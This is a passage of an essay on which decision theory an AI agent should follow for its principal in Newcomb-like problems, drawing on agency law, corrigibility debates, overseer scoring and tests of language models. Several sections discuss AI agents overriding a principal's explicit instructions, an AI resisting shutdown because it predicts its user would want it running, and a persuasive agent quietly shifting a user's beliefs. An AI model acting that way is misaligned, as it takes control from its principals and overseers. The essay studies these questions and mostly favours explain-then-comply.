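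A second argument against paternalism about means is that choosing how to pursue one's ends is part of running one's own life. A parent who wants her child to read well may insist on teaching him herself, even if a tutor would do it better. Anyone who hired the tutor behind her back would serve her goal but take over something that was hers to do. This argument is weaker for someone who has delegated the task, as the causalist has, because she has given up doing it herself and keeps only her claim to say how the agent should do it.

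A third argument is that correcting someone's means requires a standard, which she may not share. As Thoma objected, correcting people's choices by expected utility theory imposes neutrality about risk on them. An agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem for a principal who accepts causal decision theory likewise imposes EDT or FDT on her.

Even if strong reasons can justify some paternalism, the agent can't count the $799,000 gap in average winnings as a strong reason without assuming that its own theory is right. By the causalist's calculation, overriding her costs her $1,000. In the petrol case, by contrast, the man and the helper agree about how bad drinking petrol would be.

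Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a case in which overriding the user seems clearly right. It would be unacceptable to set a self-driving car to match the attitude of a user who likes to drive thirty miles an hour over the limit and cut across lanes. Part of the reason is the danger to other people, which doesn't arise when an agent takes both boxes. But they also suggest that a reckless car would match only the user's stated preferences, since his deepest preferences probably include not getting hurt. An agent might say something similar about the causalist, whose deepest preference here is for money. She, however, thinks she is already acting on that preference, not on a shallower one.

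### What agency law requires

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out the United States' rules for principals and agents, which courts have developed over centuries. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) apply these rules to AI.

Under the *Restatement*, an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to her control. It must follow all her lawful instructions and make a reasonable effort to give her facts that she would want or that are material to its duties. When her instructions leave something open, it must reasonably infer what she wants done, and it may have to ask her. It must also act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and the standard is higher if it has special skills.

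Desai and Riedl illustrate how this works when an instruction is incomplete. At three in the afternoon, an employer hands his assistant an urgent document, tells him to get it to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask questions. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although other services would have charged $100 or $75. He probably has the authority to spend that much, because the matter is urgent and a reasonable person in his position could believe that his employer would agree to the expense.

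If the causalist tells her agent to take both boxes, the instruction is lawful, and the agent should take both. It may tell her why it disagrees, and perhaps it must. If she says only "Bring me as much money as you can", the agent has to work out what she wants done. An agent that knows she is a causalist can't reasonably believe she has agreed to leave the $1,000 behind, but one that doesn't know her theory has more freedom. According to Desai and Riedl, a principal who gives her agent wide discretion may later regret it, but the agent's reasonable acts still bind her.

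The duty of care is less useful in Newcomb's problem than in the saver's case. Financial advisers broadly agree that thirty years of deposits is a poor way to prepare for retirement, so a careful adviser would at least warn her. Causalists and evidentialists disagree about Newcomb's problem, so a court that asked what competent agents normally do in such circumstances would get opposite answers from them.

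Agency law sometimes allows an agent to depart from explicit instructions to do what the principal wants. Kolt cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who considers whether an agent may disregard a known preference if it makes no difference to the principal's economic interests and the agent thinks it misguided. Even if the answer is yes, this wouldn't help an agent that wants to take one box, because both it and the causalist think the principal's preference for taking both boxes makes an economic difference. They disagree about whether it gains her $1,000 or loses her a fortune.

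Applying these rules to software unchanged raises problems. The duty to inform depends on what the agent knows, and Kolt points out that researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. Frequent requests for clarification also use up the time that delegation was supposed to save. Desai and Riedl would rather treat agency law as a specification of the harms to avoid and the goals to meet, and then ask how engineers can satisfy it. They propose, among other things, that the system explain what it is about to do so that the user can stop it. An explanation given before the agent takes one box would help the causalist far more than an equally honest one given afterwards.

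In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) start from an AI system's role instead of its user's preferences. They argue that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people affected. Causalists and evidentialists might then agree on how an assistant should treat a principal it disagrees with, even though they can't agree on Newcomb's problem. Neither side would want an assistant to follow the other side's theory against its principal's explicit wishes, so both have reason to accept a rule that the assistant explain its objection and then comply.

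Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) counts it as good professional conduct to point out that a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the principal's final decision. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), an assistant should briefly note when a request may conflict with a user's longer-term goals, then respect her choice once she understands the concern. Both developers wrote these rules for everyday disagreements, such as how to fix software, not for disputes about decision theory. An agent that followed them when working for the causalist would argue for one-boxing and then take both boxes.

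### Obedience and inferred preferences

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), the AI researchers Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell compared robots that always obey a person's orders with robots that use the orders as evidence of her preferences and act on what they infer. If she never makes mistakes, a robot can't do better than to obey, because her order always picks out the best action. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that acts on the preferences it infers can do better.

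Milli and her co-authors also showed that the robot's advantage depends on its model of the person. The robot performs worse if the model leaves out something she cares about or is wrong about how rational she is. A robot that has seen someone order coffee on nine mornings might treat an order for tea on the tenth as a slip and bring her coffee anyway. That would be the wrong drink if she likes tea when it's cold and the robot's model doesn't include the weather. They suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

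This kind of model needs an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common one, on which the probability that someone chooses *c* is proportional to

exp(β × E[U(*c*)]).

The higher β is, the more reliably she picks the option with the highest expected utility. But the formula can use either EDT's or CDT's expected utility, and in Newcomb's problem this choice determines whether her order looks like a mistake. If utility is measured in thousands of dollars and β is 0.01, EDT's figures of 900 for one-boxing and 101 for two-boxing make two-boxing almost 3,000 times less likely. A robot with this model would take an order for both boxes as a slip of the tongue, or conclude that she doesn't care much about money. With CDT's figures, which differ by only 1, two-boxing is slightly more likely than one-boxing, and the order isn't unusual. By choosing which figures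 the robot uses, its designers would have decided whether the causalist was mistaken before she said anything.

More data might not solve this. If she asks for both boxes a hundred times, random error becomes a very poor explanation, but the robot could still explain her orders by a taste for two-boxing instead of a belief in CDT. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out more generally that people depart from expected utility theory in systematic ways, which a model of random error can't capture. They cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations may not rule out strange ones, such as that people try to get as little as possible of what they want.

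Armstrong has also questioned whether it is clear whom an obedient system should obey. Researchers call an AI system *corrigible* if it helps its users while leaving them in control. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to divide his fortune among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to help him decide. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photos go on top. The billionaire claims to care only about whether each grandnephew was kind, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery. Or perhaps the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but has a false picture of what he was like then. It is unclear whether the valet should serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was.

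Armstrong concludes that a powerful system would have to work out what its user really values before it could be corrigible in a strong sense, and that corrigibility would then add little. He still thinks weaker forms could be useful while people learn to build safe systems.

Christiano and Dai debated this in the comments. Christiano answered that the system should serve the current user. It should influence his values only in ways that he wants, and if he asks what it is trying to achieve in a conversation, it should tell him. Dai replied that honesty might not be enough. A system could openly suggest that the user reconsider some belief, give what it thinks are the best arguments on both sides, and answer all his questions truthfully. If it overrated certain kinds of argument, he could still end up with a false belief without noticing anything wrong. And because the system serves the current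 user, nothing would then lead it back to his earlier beliefs. Christiano accepted this risk. He hoped only for an AI system that helps people as they want it to, not one that eliminates moral error. Dai worried that small errors could compound.

The causalist is more exposed to this risk than the man with the petrol, who can check what his helper tells him by smelling the bottle. An agent that disagrees with her has to inform her by giving her arguments, which she can check only against other arguments. If the agent is much better at arguing than she is, her agreement won't be strong evidence that the agent is right. Informing is the mildest response to a mistake, but here a very persuasive agent could use it to get the same result as overriding her.

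In another exchange, Dai argued that a system that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that understands her goals and pursues them well. Christiano replied that he wanted systems to serve the preferences people would have on reflection. On his view, the user's real instruction is closer to "Make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to "Start a car company, because I hear they're profitable". Dai then pointed out that such a system might resist being switched off if it thought its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano answered that being corrigible isn't the same as serving reflective preferences, and that it might be safer to make a system corrigible even where its user would, on reflection, have preferred something else.

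This concession to obedience comes from someone sympathetic to the reflection view, and the reason for it also applies to decision theory. An agent that takes one box because it predicts its principal would eventually agree may have predicted wrongly, and if it ignores her when she objects, she can't correct the mistake.

### How much to delegate

A principal can also protect herself by deciding in advance which choices to hand over. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when it is rational to delegate to an agent whose values may differ from one's own. They find that to hand over every decision, even to an agent that shares her values, the principal must defer completely to its expectations. If she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must come to expect at least *t* as well. If their values may differ,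 the two must be almost perfectly aligned. Delegating a particular kind of decision is much easier to justify, because better information or a wider range of options can make up for some misalignment.

In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, which is worth 2 to her on average. If she lets Bob decide whether to open it, he can first rule out one of the values that isn't in the box. He would get her 2.33 on average if he shared her values. But he is equally likely to overvalue the contents by 4 or undervalue them by 3, which lowers her average to 1.92. She should therefore keep this decision, although she might well delegate another one to him.

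Herrmann and colleagues assume that principal and agent both maximise expected utility, and they don't consider disagreements about decision theory. But one can extend their approach to a causalist principal. By her calculation, a one-boxing agent loses her $1,000 each time it faces Newcomb's boxes. If she expects this to happen twice a year and the agent's better judgement earns her $5,000 a year elsewhere, she should hire it even if she can't change how it treats the boxes. An evidentialist principal should be much more reluctant to hire a causalist agent, since by her calculation it loses her $799,000 each time. So a principal can reasonably accept an agent whose decision theory she rejects, but how reasonable this is depends on her own theory.

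They also suggest that a principal could learn from experience when to delegate, at least if the stakes are low and the choice comes up often. The gambler could learn this by comparing her agent's results with her own, but the causalist couldn't learn whether her agent should take one box, because she already knows what the results will be.

### Instructions, silence and irreversible choices

On the stance, correctness and reflection views, the agent should tell the man with the petrol what is in the bottle. The views differ over the causalist, and how they differ depends on what she has told the agent and whether anyone can undo its choice.

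| | She gives an explicit instruction | She says nothing | The choice is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance view | Correct any factual errors, then obey | Use her theory if known, and otherwise ask | Confirm with her first |
| Correctness view | Follow the correct theory, unless a separate duty to obey applies | Follow the correct theory | Wait if the agent might be wrong about the theory |
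| Reflection view | Obey if she would, on reflection, want it to | Act on a forecast of her conclusion | Wait so that she can reflect |

On the stance view, an explicit instruction carries great weight but isn't always final. The causalist's instruction to take both boxes expresses a stance, but the man's request for the petrol doesn't, because it rests on a false belief. On the correctness view, her instruction gives the agent no reason to think that two-boxing is rational. But the agent may still have to obey if it promised to follow her instructions or the law requires it to. An agent unwilling to obey should tell her before she relies on it, so that she can hire another.

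On the reflection view, the agent must predict both whether its principal would come to favour one-boxing and whether she would want it to disobey her until she did. Many people would not want this even if they expected to change their minds about one-boxing, because an agent that can disobey them whenever it predicts that they will later agree is hard to control. The agent could therefore be 70% confident that she would become a one-boxer and still take both boxes because she told it to.

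Explicit instructions can also conflict. Suppose that on Monday, before the predictor acts, the causalist tells her agent to take only the opaque box and to ignore any later instruction to take both. Her own theory supports this, because the instruction can cause the predictor to fill the box. On Wednesday, with the box already filled or left empty, she tells the agent to take both. Under agency law, a principal can give new instructions throughout the relationship, which suggests that Wednesday's instruction should prevail. But if it does, a good predictor will have foreseen that, and Monday's instruction will have gained her nothing. If principals always keep the right to change their minds, they lose the benefits of commitment, which is a loss by the causalist's own standards. So an agent that wants to respect her theory should ask her on Monday whether she means to give up the right to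 change her mind, and explain what it will do on Wednesday if she does.

The correctness view is most attractive when the principal has said nothing about decision theory, since the agent isn't defying anyone. But a principal who never mentions it probably hasn't thought about it, and she may assume that the agent will do what most people in her position would want. If the agent knows that its choice would surprise her, the duty to inform gives it a reason to tell her before acting.

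All three views support caution about irreversible choices, but for different reasons. On the stance view, the agent must be sure what the principal wants, and on the reflection view, the principal needs time to work out what she wants. On the correctness view, the only reason for caution is that agents are fallible, so an agent certain of its theory would have no reason to wait. But an agent certain of its answer to Newcomb's problem would be badly overconfident, given how many experts disagree with it.

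If the choice can wait, the agent can easily call its principal, make its case and let her decide. But handing her the decision doesn't avoid the disagreement, because a predictor that can foresee the agent's choice can presumably also foresee that it will defer to a causalist, who will take both boxes. Taking the opaque box now and letting her decide about the other one later doesn't help either, because she will take the $1,000 and the predictor will probably have left the opaque box empty. An agent that follows EDT will therefore treat even calling her as evidence that the million isn't there. Asking her is its most respectful option, but it expects the call to cost her about as much as obeying her would.

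## Whose decision theory an AI agent ends up following

A developer may want an AI agent to defer to its principal's decision theory or to follow the correct one, but wanting either doesn't determine how the agent will choose. Training pushes a system towards whatever earns a high score, so its choices depend on who does the scoring, what they can see, and how the system works out which choices will score well. For example, if a causalist principal scores her agent only by the money it brings back, it could end up always taking one box in Newcomb's problem, although her own theory recommends taking both.

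### Choosing what an overseer would approve of

An AI system's *overseer* is the person or process that scores it. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur predicts how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate the actions himself.

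The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so in chess Arthur will pass over a winning move that Hugh would consider a blunder. But Christiano thinks the proposal avoids a worse problem: a system given a fixed goal and a bad decision theory may never correct either. An approval-directed agent can change how it makes decisions whenever its overseer would approve of the change. The proposal, like U′ (Christiano's score for judging actions instead of worlds), seems to let designers leave the choice between CDT and EDT to someone else.

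Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing has a 99% chance of being best. Christiano suggests that Hugh approve of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, and that his ratings also reflect how bad a collapse would be.

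### Two decision theories in one system

Oesterheld asks what such an agent does in Newcomb-like problems if the ratings reflect expected utility. In his model, the agent acts and the overseer then scores the action. She knows everything the agent knows. She may also have observed something about the world, *o*, such as how much money the agent made. Her score, R, is the utility she expects given the action and *o*, and she can calculate it in two ways:

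E[U | a, o] if she uses EDT, or E[U | do(a), o] if she uses CDT.

The agent wants a high score, so it has to estimate what each action will earn, and it can also do this in two ways:

E[R | a] if it uses EDT, or E[R | do(a)] if it uses CDT.

A causalist overseer cannot both report her most accurate estimate of the agent's winnings and reward the choice she considers rational. Once the agent has chosen, she agrees that EDT's formula gives the most accurate estimate, which is $101,000 for two-boxing and $900,000 for one-boxing. But if she reports those figures, she rewards one-boxing, which she considers irrational. To reward two-boxing, she has to use CDT's formula. If she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty before she learns what the agent did, she will report $501,000 for two-boxing and $500,000 for one-boxing, although neither figure is what she expects the agent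 to have made.

Oesterheld proves that whose theory prevails depends on what the overseer has observed. The agent's theory prevails if her observation tells her so much about the outcome that knowing the action would add nothing, while the overseer's prevails if she observes only the action. The last column shows what the agent does in Newcomb's problem for each of the eight combinations.

| What the overseer scores from | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Theory that prevails | Boxes taken |
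|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payoff | CDT | EDT | CDT | Both |
| The payoff | CDT | CDT | CDT | Both |
| The payoff | EDT | EDT | EDT | One |
| The payoff | EDT | CDT | EDT | One |
| The action alone | CDT | EDT | EDT | One |
| The action alone | CDT | CDT | CDT | Both |
| The action alone | EDT | EDT | EDT | One |
| The action alone | EDT | CDT | CDT | Both |

For the first four rows, suppose the overseer counts the money before scoring. If she finds $1,000,000, she gives a score of $1,000,000 whichever formula she uses, so both formulas reduce to E[U | o]. To predict its score, the agent has to predict the money, and it uses its own theory to do so. The proof relies on the *law of total expectation*, which says that what one expects now is the average of what one will expect after learning more. The agent's expectation of the overseer's better-informed estimate is therefore just its own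 expectation of U:

E[R | a] = E[U | a] for an evidentialist agent, and

E[R | do(a)] = E[U | do(a)] for a causalist agent.

An evidentialist agent takes one box because it expects a score of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. A causalist agent takes both because it expects $1,000 more for two-boxing, however likely the box is to be full. Each agent chooses this way even if its overseer accepts the other's decision theory.

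For the other four rows, suppose the winnings go into an investment that the overseer can't see, so she scores the action alone. What is in the box no longer affects the score. The action affects it, but only because she reads the action and applies her formula. Setting the action from outside and learning that the agent took it therefore have the same implications for the score:

E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a].

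Causalist and evidentialist agents now expect the same scores and make the same choice. An evidentialist overseer gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Even a causalist agent then takes one box, because doing so causes it to get a higher score. A causalist overseer gives two-boxing $1,000 more whatever she thinks the box holds, so even an evidentialist agent takes both. (She may also have private information about how to calculate the score, such as preferences that she can't express in a form the agent can use. The agent's action is no evidence about this information, so both kinds of agent average over it in the same way.)

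### When the overseer should look in the box

An overseer who wants her own decision theory to govern the agent should therefore score each action before making new observations. This matters for the stance view because a causalist who instead rewards the agent by results leaves the choice to whatever theory the agent happens to use, even though rewarding by results can look like a neutral way to have it serve its principal. Scoring can also thwart a developer who accepts the correctness view. If the developer builds in EDT and causalist customers then score the agent's actions without seeing the payoffs, the agent will take both boxes.

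Oesterheld points out that scoring early makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. Suppose an evidentialist overseer believes the predictor is 90% accurate, but it is right only half the time. One-boxing then earns $500,000 on average and two-boxing $501,000. If the overseer never sees the money, she will keep giving one-boxing a score of $900,000, and the agent will keep earning $1,000 less on average than it could.

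She might try to compromise by checking the payoff occasionally. This is risky for a causalist overseer whose agent follows EDT. Suppose she scores 99% of choices by the action alone and a random 1% by the money. By the agent's reckoning, one-boxing lowers its score by $1,000 when she doesn't check and raises it by $799,000 on average when she does, for an expected gain of 0.01 × $799,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $7,000. She would have to check fewer than one choice in 800 for the agent to take both boxes. An evidentialist overseer with a causalist agent can check far more often, up to 799 choices in 800, and the agent will still take one box. Oesterheld advises an overseer who wants to use both kinds of information to make sure that she and the agent have the same decision theory.

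The proof covers only a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, though that decision could be the choice of a policy. It considers only CDT and EDT. It also relies on the law of total expectation, which requires the overseer's scoring and the agent's choice to use some form of expected utility, so it doesn't cover an overseer who weights outcomes with Kate's cautious risk function. Oesterheld leaves out logical, non-causal connections between copies of a program, although he expects the results to extend to them. That extension matters because copies are one of the main reasons to expect AI systems to face these problems.

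### Learning by trial and error

Oesterheld assumes that the agent already follows CDT or EDT, but an AI system that learns by trial and error may start with neither. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of how much reward each action brings. They usually take the action with the highest estimate but sometimes try another, and they update their estimates from the rewards they receive.

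In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's *policy*, meaning the probability with which it takes each action, but can't foresee what it will do on a particular occasion. If the learner takes one box with probability *p*, the opaque box is full with probability *p*. With the usual prizes, the average rewards are

$1,000,000 × *p* for one-boxing, and

$1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 for two-boxing.

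Suppose the learner one-boxes 99% of the time. It earns an average of $990,000 when it one-boxes and $991,000 when it tries two-boxing, so it starts to two-box more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, but two-boxing still pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. The learner ends up taking both boxes and earning $1,000 each time, although it would have earned $1,000,000 each time by always one-boxing.

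Bell and colleagues prove a more general result about *ratifiable* policies, in which every action the agent takes is the best one available to an agent that follows that policy. A value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if it keeps trying every action, its estimates become accurate, and it eventually almost always takes the action that looks best. Under any other policy, it would find a better action by experimenting and switch to it. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that stops experimenting too early can settle on one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing pays more.

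The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. In the standard version, the predictor forecasts the choice itself with a fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues note that this is an ordinary learning problem if the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. One-boxing earns far more on average, so the agent will learn to take one box. The same program therefore ends up choosing as a causalist would in one environment and as an evidentialist would in the other, though nobody gave it a decision theory. Bell and colleagues consider the version with a known policy more realistic for AI, because a system can act almost at random while others work out its probabilities from its source code.

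A manufacturer of self-driving cars, for example, might have its cars choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and find that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But if the cars always drive carefully, other drivers will learn this and cut in front of them. The experiment would overstate the benefits of careful driving, because during it other drivers didn't know which style to expect each day.

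Some value-based learners never settle on a policy. In the problem where Death predicts whether you will go to Damascus or Aleppo, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that almost always takes the action that looks best can't follow this policy, so it keeps switching between the cities. In simulations of a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, such learners switched between actions in longer and longer cycles. There may be no stable answer to the question of whose decision theory such a system follows.

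These results don't apply to every learning method. Bell and colleagues cite work showing that a learner that assigns values to whole policies instead of actions ends up with the policy with the highest expected utility by EDT's standard. They leave policy-gradient methods to future research. These methods adjust a system's probabilities directly, and developers commonly use them for language models.

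### What language models choose

Language models first learn to predict text, including text by people who disagree about Newcomb's problem, and their developers then reward some kinds of answers over others. Nobody can infer a model's decision theory from this process, so researchers question the models directly. In December 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026), they found that models with greater general ability and a better understanding of decision theory were more likely to take one box. The models they tested are now well out of date.

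Researchers have since tested newer models with DTBench, a Redwood Research benchmark whose questions were mostly written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, which test whether a model can reason about these problems, and 130 about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. Random guessing would get 40% of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right. The best models therefore understand the dispute well enough to follow either side.

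*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models gave answers more favourable to EDT on the questions about attitudes. But in a comment on the blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, members of the team behind the questions say that EDT and FDT almost always agree on them, so the trend could equally be towards FDT. According to the post, Opus 4.7 says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. In one question modelled on the smoking lesion, it also chose the equivalent of not smoking, although the commenter thinks both EDT and FDT recommend the equivalent of smoking.

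Another of the questions is whether an AI assistant must warn its user, Alice, when it notices that her program will make an AI agent behave more like a causalist than an evidentialist. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. The commenter warns that this answer may have little to do with which theory the model prefers. Still, it suggests that a principal shouldn't count on such an assistant to raise the subject.

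The smoking lesion problem helps distinguish FDT from standard EDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports the personal answers of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. Six also chose to smoke, and the seventh, Qwen3-Max, declined to answer the smoking question. One-boxing and smoking together fit FDT, but they also fit a version of EDT on which someone who notices her desire to smoke already has the evidence about her lesion, so smoking tells her nothing more. The author calls the test exploratory and suspects that its wording affected the answers.

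A follow-up question makes it harder to attribute any theory to these models. It reduced the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing is then worth about $991 by EDT's formula and two-boxing about $1,010, so EDT and FDT, like CDT, recommend two-boxing. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two-boxing, and the other models didn't. Some of them may have assumed a nearly perfect predictor, since one-boxing is still worth more if the predictor is over 99.95% accurate. But Grok 4 calculated nearly the same figures as DeepSeek and still took one box, which none of the three theories recommends.

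### What they do in a prisoner's dilemma

Kundu and colleagues tested how models choose in a game, rather than their opinions about a puzzle. Nine models each played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against another AI agent, after being told how similar the two agents were, from 0% to 100%. An agent that follows CDT should defect whatever the score, as long as its choice doesn't affect its opponent's. An agent could instead treat the score as the chance that its opponent will make the same change of plan as it does. In this version of the game, such an agent does better by cooperating if the score is above 50%.

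When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, each reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, on the grounds that it had no control over the other agent's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, but it stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

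The models' written reasoning suggests that most of those that cooperated were trying to do well for themselves, not to be kind. Yet they didn't consistently treat similarity as evidence. An evidentialist would cooperate only if the similarity score were a sign of what the other agent will do. Three models often cooperated even when the researchers told them only that a score existed but was unavailable. In another test, the researchers said the score came from comparing the agents' coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how an agent will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

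Because of these differences, a principal's choice of model can amount to a choice of decision theory. Suppose two causalist companies each send DeepSeek V4 Pro to play this game and tell it that the two agents are 90% similar. The agents will probably cooperate, although neither company thinks the similarity is a reason to cooperate. If two evidentialist companies send GPT 5.4 mini instead, their agents will probably both defect. In each case, the agents could do the opposite of what their companies' theories recommend, even though each was trying to win as much as possible for its side.

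One-boxing is also a questionable default for an agent that knows nothing about its principal's theory. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that the general public splits about evenly on Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, two-boxing was the most common answer, at about 39%. If the seven models' answers are typical, an agent built on one of them will disagree with roughly half the people it might work for.

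The post suggests several reasons why the models agree. One-boxing may be more popular in the texts they learned from, or human raters may have preferred answers that sound thoughtful and cooperative. One-boxing may also be right. The more capable models lean further towards it, which a defender of the correctness view could cite as evidence. But models trained on similar texts may share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the conclusion independently.

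If raters are the reason, Oesterheld's result helps to explain how. A rater who reads a model's answer to a hypothetical Newcomb's problem never sees a payoff, so she scores the action alone, and her own decision theory determines which action is rewarded. But she works for the developer, who usually trains the model before the principal has anything to do with it. The model may therefore learn to satisfy the rater's theory, and the principal's theory can influence it only later, through what the principal tells it.

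### Telling a model which theory to use

No published study seems to have tested whether a language model adopts the decision theory its user states. There is no direct evidence about how often an agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem for a principal who told it she was a causalist.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to addressing this issue. It contains two instructions for how a model should answer Newcomb-like questions. One is to answer as someone who trusts predictive systems and takes one box. The other is to answer as someone who prefers immediate, guaranteed rewards, doubts such systems and takes both boxes. A model could obey either without following its principal's decision theory, because each also specifies which answer to give. The second is also a poor description of a causal decision theorist, who can accept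 that the predictor is 90% accurate, not care about getting the money sooner, and still take both boxes.

Success on DTBench shows that the best models can work out what a stated theory recommends, but not that they would act on it for someone else. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would, because the models often followed a participant's earlier choices when these conflicted with her written instructions. But those instructions concerned risk, and a principal who simply says she is a causalist may have given the model no choices that conflict with her statement.

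A direct test would have a model choose for a principal in Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and the smoking lesion, which together distinguish CDT, EDT and FDT. Researchers would compare its choices when the principal states a theory, when she states a rival theory and when she says nothing. The instructions should leave out the recommended option, so that the model has to work it out from the theory. The test should also include ordinary work tasks, such as negotiating with another copy of the same program, because a model that recognises Newcomb's problem may repeat a familiar answer but act differently when it negotiates.
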